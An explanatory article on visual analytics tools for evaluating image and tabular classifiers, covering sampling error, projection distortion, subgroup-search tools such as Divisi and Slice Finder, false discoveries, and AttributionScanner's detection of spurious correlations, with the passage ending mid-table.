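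The researchers conclude that people estimate accuracy fairly reliably, and better than cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the model on some of the labelled images and tests it on the rest. Cross-validation is a weak baseline here because a test on 20 random images has a standard error of about ten percentage points when the true accuracy is 75%. A person could reduce this to about four points by counting the mistakes in 100 randomly chosen predictions.

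On average, participants spent 32 seconds on a task, or less than a tenth of a second per image, so they must have judged many images at a glance or not at all. The animal photos took longer than the clothing (35 seconds against 29) and needed more zooming and panning, but the average error was similar. People who spent more time made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.62). Quick participants tended to zoom in on a few images, while slower ones covered large parts of the display. The quick participants may also have been less careful, so the correlation doesn't prove that extra time would help them.

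The layout made little measurable difference. Grouping by predicted class had almost no effect on the size of the error (p = 0.81), the time taken or the amount of zooming and panning. The evidence on similarity is less clear. People underestimated accuracy by 1.6 points on average with the strongest similarity, compared with 7.7 and 6.3 points with the weaker versions, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.087). With only 24 people at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of several points, a risk that Grossmann and colleagues warn of. Participants had no significant preference for any layout. Overall, 72% felt confident in their estimates, whatever the layout.

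Grossmann and colleagues suggest that the layout mattered little because users had to inspect the pictures anyway, and could zoom in anywhere to see what share of a region was wrong. One region gives a good estimate of overall accuracy when errors are spread evenly. But suppose a layout has four groups of 100 images, three with an accuracy of 95% and one with 55%. The overall accuracy is 85%, but a user who inspects only one group will estimate 95% or 55%. A layout that gathers the difficult images in one place helps a user find a weak subgroup, but makes overall accuracy harder to estimate from one region.

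### Sampling error

Even a perfectly fair selection of images gives an imprecise answer. If a display shows n images drawn at random from a large collection, and a share p of the collection has some property, the standard error of the share on screen is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

If 20% of the images in a collection have a property, the standard error of the proportion estimated from a random sample of 100 images is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. About 95% of such samples would contain between 12 and 28 images with the property. Halving the error takes four times as many images. The size of the collection has little effect unless the display shows a large part of it; with 100 images out of 400, the standard error falls only to 3.5 points. This sampling error remains even if a user counts the displayed images correctly, and judging by eye adds further error.

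Comparisons between subgroups are even less precise. If a user sees 100 random images from each of two subgroups, with error rates of 20% and 30%, the standard error of the difference is about six points, so the ten-point gap could well be due to chance. Rare properties may not appear at all. If 1% of the images in a large collection have a property, more than a third of random 100-image samples will include no images with it.

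The formula applies only to random samples, but many displays choose images by position. The honeycomb display shows only the most central image in each cell. In *Concept splatters*, Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner (2022) treat such displays as sampling that can lose rare categories and subtle variations. Such displays can also over-represent a category. If 800 day photos fill 40 cells and 200 night photos fill another 40, half of the images on screen show night scenes, although only a fifth of the collection does. Showing more cells does not remove this error as long as the night photos stay more spread out than the day photos.

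### Overlap, area and distortion

Overlapping thumbnails bias the estimate the other way. If 100 yellow cars lie in a tight clump, perhaps ten are visible, while 20 red cars in a loose scatter can all be seen. A user would judge red cars to be twice as common as yellow ones, although there are actually five times as many yellow cars. Shading each part of the map by the number of images in it solves this problem but hides the pictures. Grossmann and colleagues avoided overlap in their experiment by spreading the images over the whole canvas and pushing apart any that still overlapped. Their result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary maps, where thumbnails pile up.

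The area a group of images covers is a poor guide to how many images it contains, because the usual projection methods don't guarantee each image the same amount of space. t-SNE, for example, sets a separate distance scale for every point so that each has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. A tight group and a loose one can therefore look equally spread out. *DRtool* (2025), which presents a tool for checking clusters, warns that the sizes and positions of clusters on t-SNE and UMAP maps can be unreliable.

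The problem goes beyond these two methods. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 papers on the reliability of visual analysis with projections and lists eight kinds of problem. One is distortion, which no flat map can avoid. Others include methods that do not suit the task, maps that change with the settings, and analysts who don't know the alternatives.

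Jeon and colleagues advise analysts to consider methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and to choose whichever suits the task. They recommend using experiments with human users to guide the choice, but of the 22 papers in their review that mainly teach analysts how to choose, only five report such experiments. They also caution that people prefer maps with clearly separated classes. An analyst who tries several methods and keeps the tidiest map may be choosing the one that exaggerates the clusters most.

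Some of the same researchers give more specific advice in a follow-up, *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026). They extend the warning about distances between clusters to cluster density, but judge t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding outliers. Of the 136 visual analytics papers they examined, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, often for unsuitable tasks. More than 40% of the papers did not explain their choice of method. Three of the 12 practitioners they interviewed had picked UMAP because they feared reviewers would criticise anything else.

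Papers disagree about how well t-SNE shows outliers. Jeon, Park and colleagues rely on a user study in which people identified outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* proves that t-SNE cannot place one point very far from all the others, and gives real and synthetic examples in which distant outliers end up inside ordinary clusters. Both can be right, because an outlier may be visible at the edge of a cluster without its distance being apparent. Someone estimating proportions could mistake a few unusual images inside a large cluster for typical members.

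A more faithful map may not make counting by eye easier. Jeon, Park and colleagues recommend methods such as densMAP, which preserves differences in density. On such a map, 500 nearly identical photos should take up less room than 500 varied ones, so area becomes a less reliable guide to number, though it better reflects variety. A user who needs a number is better off selecting the region and letting the program count the images in it. That count is exact, but whether the selected images belong together still depends on how well the map groups them.

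### Counting by attribute

A tool doesn't need a map if each image has recorded attributes. Google's Know Your Data, introduced in 2021, lets users filter, group and count the images in a dataset by their attributes, some of which come from existing annotations and the rest from other models. Neurohive's *Know Your Data*, a short news report, lists object labels and face detection from Google's Cloud Vision service, along with measures of sharpness and brightness.

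*A Dataset Exploration Case Study with Know Your Data* (Díaz and Denton, 2021) applied the tool to COCO Captions, a set of more than 300,000 images with five human-written captions each. One view compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. The expected number is the product of the two words' counts divided by the total number of captions. "Attractive" occurred 12 times with "male", "man" or "boy", compared with about 60 expected by chance, a ratio of 0.2. With the corresponding female words, it occurred 2.62 times as often as expected, a difference that people could not reliably find by scrolling through the images.

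The counts are exact, but they only measure how often words appear in the annotations. "Old" and "running" occurred together less often than expected, which might suggest that the dataset has few pictures of older people running. When Díaz and Denton looked at the images included in this count, they found several locomotives and no older people. Annotators may also have left out a person's age, so the low count doesn't prove that the dataset has few older people.

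Attributes from a model bring that model's errors with them. If a detector recognises a share s of the images that have a property, and wrongly flags a share f of those that do not, the tool will report

s × p + f × (1 − p)

in place of the true share p. Take the invented set of 800 day photos and 200 night photos, and a detector that finds 90% of the night photos but also flags 5% of the day photos. It flags 180 + 40 = 220 photos, so the reported share is 22% instead of 20%. For a property that only 5% of images have, the same detector would report 9.25%, almost double. Unlike sampling error, this bias does not shrink as the dataset grows.

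The same mistakes also distort error rates. The classifier's recorded accuracy was 70% at night and 95% by day. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, accuracy on the 220 flagged photos is (180 × 0.70 + 40 × 0.95) / 220, or about 75%, which makes the classifier look better at night than it is. Dark or blurred photos may well confuse both models, and the figure could then be further off in either direction.

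A user can estimate s and f by checking random samples of flagged and unflagged images by hand, and then use them to correct the reported share. Glancing at the images to see whether a figure looks plausible is a weaker check. In *Visual Validation versus Visual Estimation* (2023), people who judged whether a given average fitted a scatterplot accepted values that were less accurate than their own estimates. The same may not be true of images, but a tool could guard against the effect by asking for the user's estimate before showing its own.

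The correction may need repeating when the detector changes. HUMAN Protocol, a vendor, ran the same test of Cloud Vision's Safe Search filter twice and counted 15 false positives in 2025 and 435 in 2026. This is one vendor's test of one filter, but it shows why a tool should record when a model supplied each attribute. Know Your Data seems to be dormant, as its public repository last changed in October 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms. It offered a fixed set of attributes, whereas newer tools such as ProbeScout build them on request.

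### From the test set to actual use

The proportions in a test set, whether estimated or counted exactly, don't show what images the model will receive in use. If a participant correctly says that 20% of the test photos were taken at night, that figure reflects how someone assembled the test set. Google's *Responsible AI 实践*, a guide to good practice in Chinese and English, gives the example of a shoe detector trained on stock photos, which works best on stock photos and less well on pictures from users' phones. Testing it only on stock photos would not reveal the problem, even if someone described the test set accurately.

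The test set is best compared with a random sample of images from actual use, with the same attributes measured in the same way on both. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation compares datasets like this by computing the distribution of every feature in each one and showing the distributions side by side in charts based on Facets. For photos, the features would have to be attributes such as time of day.

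A developer who knows each subgroup's share of the photos in use can predict overall accuracy by reweighting the subgroup accuracies. If 50 of 100 random photos from use were taken at night, the predicted accuracy is 82.5%, as before. The night share has a standard error of five points, and each point changes the prediction by a quarter of a point, so the prediction's standard error from this source is only about 1.25 points. The larger risk is that night photos from users' phones are harder than those in the test set, in which case the 70% accuracy on night photos no longer holds. The detector that supplies the time of day may also do worse on phone photos. To check for both problems, someone has to label a sample of the photos from use by hand with the time of day and the correct class.

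## Divisi: searching tables for subgroups with unusual error rates

When every example has recorded attributes, a program can compute the error rate of any subgroup that a user names, but it is hard to know which ones to name. A table with 20 attributes of five values each contains 100 subgroups defined by one attribute, such as "aged 45 to 65". It contains 4,750 defined by two attributes (190 pairs of attributes, each with 25 combinations of values) and 142,500 defined by three.

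Checking attributes one at a time can miss subgroups on which a model performs poorly. *FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a classifier's accuracy is between 66.6% and 72.2% on every subgroup defined by one attribute, but as low as 40% on a subgroup defined by two.

Divisi, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, searches large tables for subgroups with unusual error rates and lets the user steer the results. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) treat this work as exploring data rather than testing hypotheses, which makes the tool flexible but leaves open how many of the subgroups it finds are real.

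### Naming subgroups or searching for them

FairVis mostly relies on the user to define subgroups. Ticking "race" and "sex" creates one subgroup for every combination of race and sex. Each subgroup appears as a line on a strip of accuracy values, and on further strips for measures such as the false positive rate. The user can hide small subgroups with a slider. FairVis suits people who already know which groups they have to check.

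FairVis runs k-means clustering on the table and suggests the clusters where the model performs worst. It describes each cluster by its most uniform attributes, so a cluster that is 99% male is described as male. But the clustering ignores the model's errors, and there is no reason to expect errors to follow the clusters. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) tried k-means as a baseline in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* and found that the model performed about as well inside the average cluster as outside it.

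Their own tool, Slice Finder, searches for the errors directly. It starts with subgroups defined by one attribute, then adds a second and a third. For each subgroup it compares the model's average loss, a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions, with the average loss on all other examples. The difference has to be statistically significant, and the effect size has to exceed a threshold that the user sets:

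effect size = √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside).

An effect size of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. Once a subgroup qualifies, Slice Finder stops adding conditions to it, because further conditions would only pick out smaller parts of a problem the user already knows about.

Chung and colleagues ran the search on 30,000 census records, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The largest subgroup it reported was people married to a civilian, with 14,065 members and an effect size of 0.58. The top five also included 67 people with a capital gain of exactly 4,386, with an effect size of 0.94. A version of the search that uses a decision tree reported one subgroup of only five people.

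In *SliceTeller*, Zhang, Ono and colleagues (2022) combine automatic search with an estimate of the effects of retraining the model to favour one subgroup, including any loss of accuracy elsewhere. They worked with engineers who had been writing rules by hand to divide up their test data. Some were building a fire detector for video. Zhang (2023) explains in *Visual Analytics for Domain-Specific Knowledge Exploration and Exploitation* that each video came with its location, time of day and smoke density, so a method for tables also worked on pictures.

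Sivaraman and colleagues object that automatic tools usually return a fixed list of subgroups ranked by a single criterion. The searches also become much slower when a table has hundreds or thousands of attributes.

### Searching from a sample of rows

Divisi runs inside a Jupyter notebook, the environment in which many data scientists write code. A user supplies a table and at least one outcome, such as whether the model got each row wrong. Numerical attributes have to be divided into ranges first. With the default settings, the search works as follows:

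1. Divisi picks 100 rows at random. The user can restrict the choice to rows that the model got wrong.
2. For each row, it scores every one-attribute rule that the row satisfies. In a table with 20 attributes, a row satisfies 20 of the 100 possible rules.
3. It keeps the 50 best rules under each scoring function and extends them with the row's other values, dropping any subgroup that contains less than 1% of the data.
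4. It repeats the third step until the rules have three attributes, then combines the results from all the rows.

The saving comes from looking only at subgroups that contain a sampled row. Each row belongs to 190 of the 4,750 two-attribute subgroups, one for each pair of attributes. The price is that Divisi cannot find a subgroup if the sample includes none of its members. For a subgroup that makes up a share p of the rows, the chance of missing it with n sampled rows is

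(1 − p)ⁿ.

With 100 sampled rows, the chance of missing a subgroup is 37% if it has 1% of the data and less than 1% if it has 5%. This chance doesn't depend on the size of the table, so the method works on large tables. If the rows are sampled from the errors, the chance of missing a subgroup with 1% of the data and twice the average error rate falls to 13%, because that subgroup accounts for 2% of the errors.

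The third step can lose subgroups too. Two attributes may cause errors only in combination, so neither scores well alone. With 20 attributes this is harmless at first, because Divisi keeps 50 rules, enough for all 20 one-attribute rules. With 2,000 attributes, Divisi may discard both rules before it tries them together.

Sivaraman and colleagues compared Divisi with two exhaustive methods on three datasets. On census records with 12 attributes and airline surveys with 22, Divisi took about as long as a search similar to Slice Finder's. On about 200,000 reviews with 2,000 attributes, it was up to 100 times faster than that search, and the other exhaustive method ran out of memory. Divisi found more of the top 50 subgroups when it sampled more rows or the minimum subgroup size was larger.

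### Scoring a subgroup

Divisi has six ranking functions. One compares a subgroup's error rate with the average, and the coverage function gives the share of all errors that fall in the subgroup. The size function favours subgroups close to an ideal size, and the simplicity function favours rules with few attributes. The interaction function checks whether every attribute in a rule contributes to the error rate. The sixth function is for numerical outcomes and measures how far the subgroup's average is from the overall average.

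The table compares two subgroups that Sivaraman and colleagues report from census data, again with a model that predicts income. The size scores, which have a maximum of 1, are based on an ideal size of 10% of the data and a spread of 10 percentage points, both chosen here for illustration.

| | Married, no capital gains or losses | Husbands with a vocational associate degree and no capital gains |
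|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 38% | 1.6% |
| Error rate | 25.3% | 31.6% |
| Error rate divided by the average | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Coverage | 83% | 4.4% |
| Size score | 0.02 | 0.70 |

Of every 1,000 people, 380 are in the married subgroup, and the model is wrong about 25.3% of them, or 96 people. It is wrong about 116 people overall, so the subgroup's coverage (its share of all errors) is 96 / 116, or 83%. Among the other 620 people, the model makes only 20 errors, a rate of about 3%.

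That low rate does not necessarily mean that the model is better at distinguishing high earners from low earners among the other 620 people. Cabrera and colleagues point out that if 95% of a subgroup has the same label, a model can reach 95% accuracy by always predicting that label. If few unmarried people in the data earn more than $50,000, predicting a low income for every unmarried person would be right nearly every time.

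Divisi calculates the interaction score by dividing the subgroup's error rate by the highest rate among the simpler versions of its rule, including the rate for the whole dataset. Sivaraman and colleagues give an example from a different dataset, in which raters judged language models' responses to 38,000 prompts. Both responses were unsafe for 84% of the prompts that contained a word like "enforcement" and a word like "law". The rate was 80% for the "enforcement" words alone and 52% for the "law" words alone. The score is 84 / 80 = 1.05, so the "law" words add very little to the rate.

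Users can switch each function on or off and choose one of four weights for it. The list reorders at once because Divisi has already found the best candidates for each function, but reordering cannot bring up a subgroup that the search never reached. Weighting the error rate puts the husbands with vocational degrees above the larger married subgroup, while weighting coverage reverses the order. A developer who wants to raise overall accuracy should start with the subgroup that has 83% of the errors, but someone looking for the people for whom the model is most often wrong should weight the error rate.

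### Editing rules and comparing subgroups

Each row of the results table shows a rule and its figures. Clicking an attribute in the rule turns it off, and a menu offers other values for it. Sivaraman and colleagues used this to find that the "enforcement" words were nearly sufficient alone. Users can also type their own rule, which helps when they suspect an attribute that the search did not return.

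Searches often return several descriptions of nearly the same people, such as "married" and "husband". Divisi shows this overlap in its Subgroup Map, a t-SNE projection of the table. The map merges nearby rows with the same outcome and subgroup memberships into bubbles, and fills in the bubbles that represent errors. Each subgroup the user selects adds a coloured arc to the borders of its bubbles. Bubbles with two colours show an overlap, and filled bubbles without a border are errors that no selected subgroup covers. The user can draw a line around these errors and search again for rules that describe them.

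Distortion matters less here than on the maps in the earlier sections, because rules determine which items belong to a subgroup and the map only displays the result. A panel beside the map gives the size and error rate of each overlap. In the prompt data, 15.9% of prompts had one safe and one unsafe response. The rate was 29% among prompts asking for addresses, and over 38% among those that also contained "try" or "trying". Sivaraman and colleagues noticed this small overlap on the map and doubt they would have found it otherwise.

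### What 13 data scientists did with it

Sivaraman and colleagues watched 13 data scientists use Divisi in one-hour video calls, thinking aloud as they worked. Nine had analysed subgroups before, but none had used a specialised tool. The data came from a survey of 129,880 airline passengers, 57% of whom were dissatisfied. Participants first looked for the kinds of passenger who were dissatisfied, then for subgroups on which a model that predicts satisfaction had an error rate above its average of 4.8%.

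Eleven people ranked subgroups by the rate of dissatisfaction or error, and seven also spent time on coverage. In the second task, eight noticed that the model often misjudged customers outside the loyalty programme, and seven noticed the same for passengers who had given several neutral ratings. Four had expected flight delays to matter a lot, but delays rarely appeared in the list. One of the four typed in a rule for long departure delays and compared its figures with the rest before accepting the result.

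Six participants edited rules to see how attributes worked together. One switched between economy and business class and concluded that in-flight service mattered less to economy passengers. Nine participants, mainly those with more experience of subgroup analysis, used the map. Six of the nine used it to discard subgroups that covered the same passengers. One started with the top five subgroups and found that three were enough to cover the same people. Another said that without the map they would have believed their subgroups were representative, but with it they could see that "many errors are missing".

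The same features drew most of the complaints. Six people found the map hard to understand at first, and five said the same of the ranking functions. Four thought that rules about neutral ratings gave the airline nothing to act on. Five wondered whether some attributes had appeared by chance or through a misleading correlation, which they could not check in Divisi.

The study is good evidence that data scientists can learn the tool within an hour and will use most of it. It doesn't show that they found the right subgroups, because the researchers did not score the conclusions or compare Divisi with another method. Surprise is also weak evidence, since a false pattern can be as surprising as a true one.

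### Exploration and false discoveries

Sivaraman and colleagues want subgroup analysis to be part of exploratory data analysis, which the statistician John Tukey described as "looking at data to see what it seems to say". They argue that analysts often begin without a clear question and change their criteria as they learn, whereas tools for testing hypotheses work best for patterns that an expert already has in mind. They also consider p-value thresholds less suitable when analysts explore several measures at once.

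The main objection is the problem of multiple comparisons. Suppose a program tests 1,000 subgroups on which the model does no worse than average. At the usual 5% threshold, it will flag about 50 of them by chance. If 100 of the 1,000 instead have a real problem and the test detects 80 of these, it will also flag about 45 of the other 900 by chance, so more than a third of the flagged subgroups will be false. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) gives a similar example, with about five bogus correlations among 13.

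Exploratory analysis has the same problem if people believe what they find. Hullman and Gelman (2021) argue in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference* that exploring always involves some inference, because a pattern can only be surprising relative to an expectation. They cite an experiment in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), in which 28 analysts explored samples from populations whose true properties were known. Over 60% of the conclusions that the analysts considered reliable were spurious. They used charts without a subgroup search, but a program that checks thousands of subgroups makes far more comparisons than a person can.

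How much this matters depends heavily on the size of the subgroups. If a model is right on 15 of 25 examples, its accuracy is 60%, with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 25) = 0.098,

or about ten percentage points. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%. If it is really 75%, a sample of 25 will still show 60% or less about 7% of the time. Among 1,000 such subgroups, a search would find around 70 that look this bad, and it would put them at the top of the list. With 400 examples in each subgroup, it would almost certainly find none.

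A minimum size is therefore the simplest protection. Divisi's default of 1% works well for the airline survey. Even if only half of the passengers are used to measure error rates, the smallest permitted subgroup has about 650 people, and an error rate of 4.8% has a standard error of 0.8 points. A subgroup with twice the average error rate would be very unlikely to occur by chance, even after thousands of comparisons. The default gives less protection in a test set of 2,500 images, where a subgroup could have as few as 25.

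Other search tools combine a minimum size with a significance test. *FreaAI* (2021) uses the hypergeometric test, which gives the probability of at least as many errors in a random selection of the same size. *AutoSlicer* (2022) also saves time by not adding conditions to subgroups below the minimum size, since more conditions can't make them larger.

A stricter threshold helps too. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005% for 1,000 subgroups. However, it misses many real problems and requires knowing the number of tests in advance. Slice Finder uses a method called alpha-investing, which starts with a budget for false positives, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery. The user can then keep testing for as long as they like.

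Divisi instead searches one part of the table, the discovery set, and calculates the figures it shows users from a held-back part, the evaluation set. If 50 subgroups pass a 5% test by chance in the discovery set, only two or three should pass again in the evaluation set. Applying the Bonferroni correction to those 50 lowers the chance of even one false result to about 5%.

This protection weakens once the user starts to interact. Divisi reorders the list by the figures from the evaluation set, so the top subgroup may be there partly by chance. Each rule the user edits adds another comparison on the same data. *VizRec* (2018) describes testing every finding on a fresh sample as the safest remedy, but an impractical one because data is limited. A compromise is to hold back a third set until the user has settled on a few subgroups. If a test set of 10,000 were split equally into three, a subgroup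 with 1% of the data would have about 33 examples in each set, and an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of 8.5 percentage points. Collecting new examples avoids this shortage, and researchers have done this to test users' hypotheses about images.

Another option is for Divisi to count comparisons by recording every rule that a user views or edits. Zgraggen and colleagues found that correcting for everything an analyst had looked at, including the patterns they dismissed, could work about as well as using a separate validation set. Divisi could also show the uncertainty of each error rate. In an experiment by Sarma, Pu and colleagues (*Odds and insights*, 2024), people who saw displays of uncertainty made better decisions, with fewer false discoveries than if they had not corrected for multiple comparisons at all.

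Sivaraman and colleagues accept much of the objection. They warn that testing too many subgroups can produce false positives, especially in small datasets, and recommend keeping exploration separate from confirmation. But a subgroup can pass every statistical test and still have a misleading description. If "husband" and "aged 45 to 65" largely cover the same people, the error rate will be high for both, even if only age makes the predictions difficult. Testing on held-out data won't show which one is responsible. The user has to compare husbands outside that age range with other people of the same age, and there may be few of either.

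## AttributionScanner: grouping images by the regions a model uses

A search for high error rates can only find faults that cause errors in the test set. A classifier can also be right for the wrong reason, such as relying on the background instead of the object, and its accuracy stays high as long as the background matches the label. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mention a model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo, one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and one that detected pneumonia from hospital-specific markers on X-rays. A test set from the same source as the training data usually contains the same tags, snow and markers, so a good score on it is little evidence that the model does not rely on them.

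Researchers call such a misleading link between a label and an irrelevant property a spurious correlation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study the problem. They cut birds out of photos and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. A standard ResNet-50 averaged 97.3% accuracy when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted by their proportions in the training set, but its accuracy on the worst combination was only 60.0%. On CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photos, a model that detected blond hair averaged 94.8%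 accuracy, but 41.1% on the worst combination of hair colour and gender.

Sagawa and colleagues could compute these figures because they knew the background of every bird and CelebA lists each person's gender. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) is meant for images without such attributes. It groups images by the regions the model used, so that a user can find a group where the model used the wrong region, regardless of its accuracy on that group. Several of the team had worked on SliceTeller, which does need attributes. Xuan and colleagues presented AttributionScanner at IEEE VIS in November 2025.

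### From heatmaps to groups

The tool starts from Grad-CAM, a method for drawing a heatmap of the regions that count towards a prediction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which turn an image into a coarse grid of regions and compute a list of feature values for each region. For a chosen class, Grad-CAM works out how much the class score would change if each feature value changed slightly, and averages this over the grid to get one weight per feature. The heat in a region is then

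heat = max(0, a₁ × A₁ + a₂ × A₂ + …),

where A₁ is the value of the first feature in that region and a₁ is the weight of that feature. The formula sets negative totals to zero because they count against the class. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used as examples, the grid had 14 × 14 regions. A heatmap that coarse can locate a cat but can't show whether its stripes mattered.

AttributionScanner scales the heat values so that they add up to 1, multiplies each region's features by its heat, and adds up the results:

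weighted feature vector = the sum of (region features × region weight) over all regions.

In a made-up example, a photo has four regions, one showing a bird and three showing water. Each region has a value for two features, "feathers" and "water". The values are 8 and 0 for the bird region and 0 and 8 for each water region.

| Weight on the bird, and on each water region | Feathers | Water |
|---|---|---|
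| 0.25 and 0.25 (plain average) | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 and 0.1 (model relies on the bird) | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 (model relies on the water) | 0.8 | 7.2 |

An ordinary embedding resembles the first row, so it mostly describes the water, whichever part of the photo the model used. The weighted vector places the photo near other photos of feathers if the model relied on the bird, and near other photos of water if it did not. The sum also discards the positions of the regions, so a copyright tag would have the same effect in any corner.

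UMAP then reduces the vectors to two dimensions, and k-means divides the resulting map into groups. The program increases the number of groups until they are coherent enough. Coherence is the average cosine similarity between the weighted vectors of a group's members and their centre. Users can change the threshold, which was 0.8 in the case studies. An average can hide a minority of poor matches. A group in which 90 images have a similarity of 0.85 and ten have 0.40 would still pass, with an average of 0.805. Because k-means works on the two-dimensional map, distortion from UMAP can also put images in the wrong group, as in Embedding Atlas.

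### The mosaic and the spreading of annotations

Each group appears on the map as a tile containing a synthetic picture. The program makes this picture by adjusting pixels until the network's features for it are close to the group's average weighted vector. The program starts from the average of the group's images because random noise gives less natural results. For CelebA, it made 50 of these pictures in under three minutes on one graphics card. The border of a tile can show accuracy, confidence or a score for suspected spurious correlation. A table lists the same figures, and another panel shows the group's actual images and heatmaps. Users can also split the mosaic into four parts, one for each cell of a two-class confusion matrix.

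A user who has inspected a group double-clicks its tile and marks it "core", if the model used the right region, or "spurious". The program spreads this mark to other images on the map with an algorithm called label spreading. It repeatedly updates each image's score as

new score = α × weighted average of the other images' scores + (1 − α) × the user's mark, if any,

with larger weights for closer images. The setting α controls how far the neighbours can override the mark. The result is a "spuriousness" score between 0 and 1, which guides the user to the next group to check and can be overruled at any time.

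The method assumes that groups where the model uses the right region lie far from groups where it does not. Xuan and colleagues warn that this may fail on ImageNet, where correct groups for huskies and penguins would naturally be far apart. The same could happen with two classes, since correct groups of grey and black hair need not be close together. A high score is a good reason to open a group, but users can conclude little else from it until someone has checked the heatmaps.

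### Hair colour: a weak group and some wrong labels

Ten machine-learning experts used the tool on two datasets. The first model, a ResNet-50, classified CelebA faces as having grey hair or not, with an accuracy of 98.03%. High accuracy is easy to reach on this task because few of the faces have grey hair. In the part of CelebA tabulated in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), only 542 of 10,136 images had the label "gray hair", so a program that always answered "not gray" would be right about 95% of the time.

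The experts began with two tiles that stood apart from the rest and looked like grey hair. The heatmaps showed that the model had used the hair, so they marked both groups as core. Many groups on the far side of the mosaic then received high spuriousness scores. In some of the groups the experts inspected next, accuracy was good but the heatmaps covered the mouth or the eyes. When they sorted the table by accuracy, they found a group with only 72.41%, whose tile showed colours but no recognisable object and whose heatmaps covered the background.

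A heatmap on the mouth is also weaker evidence for "not gray" than for "gray". "Not gray" can be correct without anything in the photo standing out, but the tool scales every heatmap to a total of 1, so a faint heatmap counts as much as a strong one.

Another high-scoring group contained label errors. Its false negatives, people labelled "gray hair" whom the model had classified as "not gray", did not have grey hair. The experts found more wrong labels among the false negatives of a nearby group. These findings are plausible given Wu and colleagues' audit, in which two people checked samples of the labels and found 17% of the "gray" labels wrong, compared with 3.8% of the "not gray" labels, perhaps because nobody had defined grey hair precisely.

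The audit also shows that such a search can miss many wrong labels. If its rates hold for the whole collection, 1,000 images contain about 9 wrong "gray" labels and 36 wrong "not gray" labels, 45 in total. The model's prediction differed from the label on only about 20 images in 1,000. At least 25 of the 45 wrong labels must therefore match the model's prediction, so a search among misclassified images would not find them.

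Xuan and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for reading the table and the heatmaps together. High accuracy with the wrong regions suggests a spurious correlation, while low accuracy with the correct regions suggests label errors. The second part of the rule only suggests which groups to check for wrong labels. A model that uses the hair and disagrees with the label may well be right, but it may also have misjudged the colour, because blond hair can look grey in bright light. The heatmap would cover the hair in either case. In the case study, the experts came across the wrong labels by sorting the groups by spuriousness, not by looking for low accuracy with correct regions.

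### Waterbirds: relying on the background

The second model classified Waterbirds images with 85.74% accuracy. The experts sorted the groups by accuracy and opened the least accurate one, where the heatmaps covered the water. They marked it as spurious, and the spread scores helped them find a similar group nearby. In a group elsewhere on the map, the model had relied on the land behind the birds and classified many waterbirds as landbirds.

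Two groups far from these had heatmaps on the birds. Xuan and colleagues compared the photos in one of them with those in the land group. The birds in the first group looked very much alike, whereas in the land group the backgrounds were alike and the birds varied. They conclude that the model uses whichever feature is more consistent. This idea is useful because a developer could collect photos of the land group's birds against more varied backgrounds, but it rests on a comparison of two groups out of 46.

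The experts already knew about the bias and were asked to proceed as if they did not. The case study therefore shows that the tool can display a known fault clearly, but it is weaker evidence that someone would discover an unknown one.

Waterbirds also has wrong labels, which the account of the case study doesn't mention. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds were labelled as waterbirds because their species have similar names. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) counts three affected species. With corrected labels, the worst-group accuracy of one standard training method rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. Some of the "waterbirds" in the land group that the model classified as landbirds may therefore have been landbirds. If the heatmaps covered the background, the rule of thumb would have pointed to a spurious correlation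 rather than wrong labels.

### Retraining with noise

After the experts had marked the groups, Xuan and colleagues retrained both models. They used a method from *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) that adds random noise to the parts of an image that a model should ignore. For images in spurious groups, AttributionScanner adds the noise where the heatmap values are high. They trained one version of each model using only the groups that the experts had marked, and another using the spread scores as well.

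Singla and colleagues also supplied the measure of success, relative core sensitivity (RCS). It compares a model's accuracy in two tests. Core accuracy is the accuracy with noise everywhere except on the object or feature that defines the class. Spurious accuracy is the accuracy with noise on that object or feature. If a is the average of the two, then

RCS = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a)).

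The denominator is the largest possible gap between two accuracies with that average. For example, a model with a core accuracy of 80% and a spurious accuracy of 60% has an average of 70%. The largest possible gap is 60 points, between 100% and 40%, so the RCS is 20 / 60 = 0.33.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, original model | 98.0% | 97.9% | 97.6% | 0.068 |
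| CelebA, experts' marks | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.9% | 0.216 |
| CelebA, spread marks | 98.1% | 98.2% | 96.0% | 0.369 |
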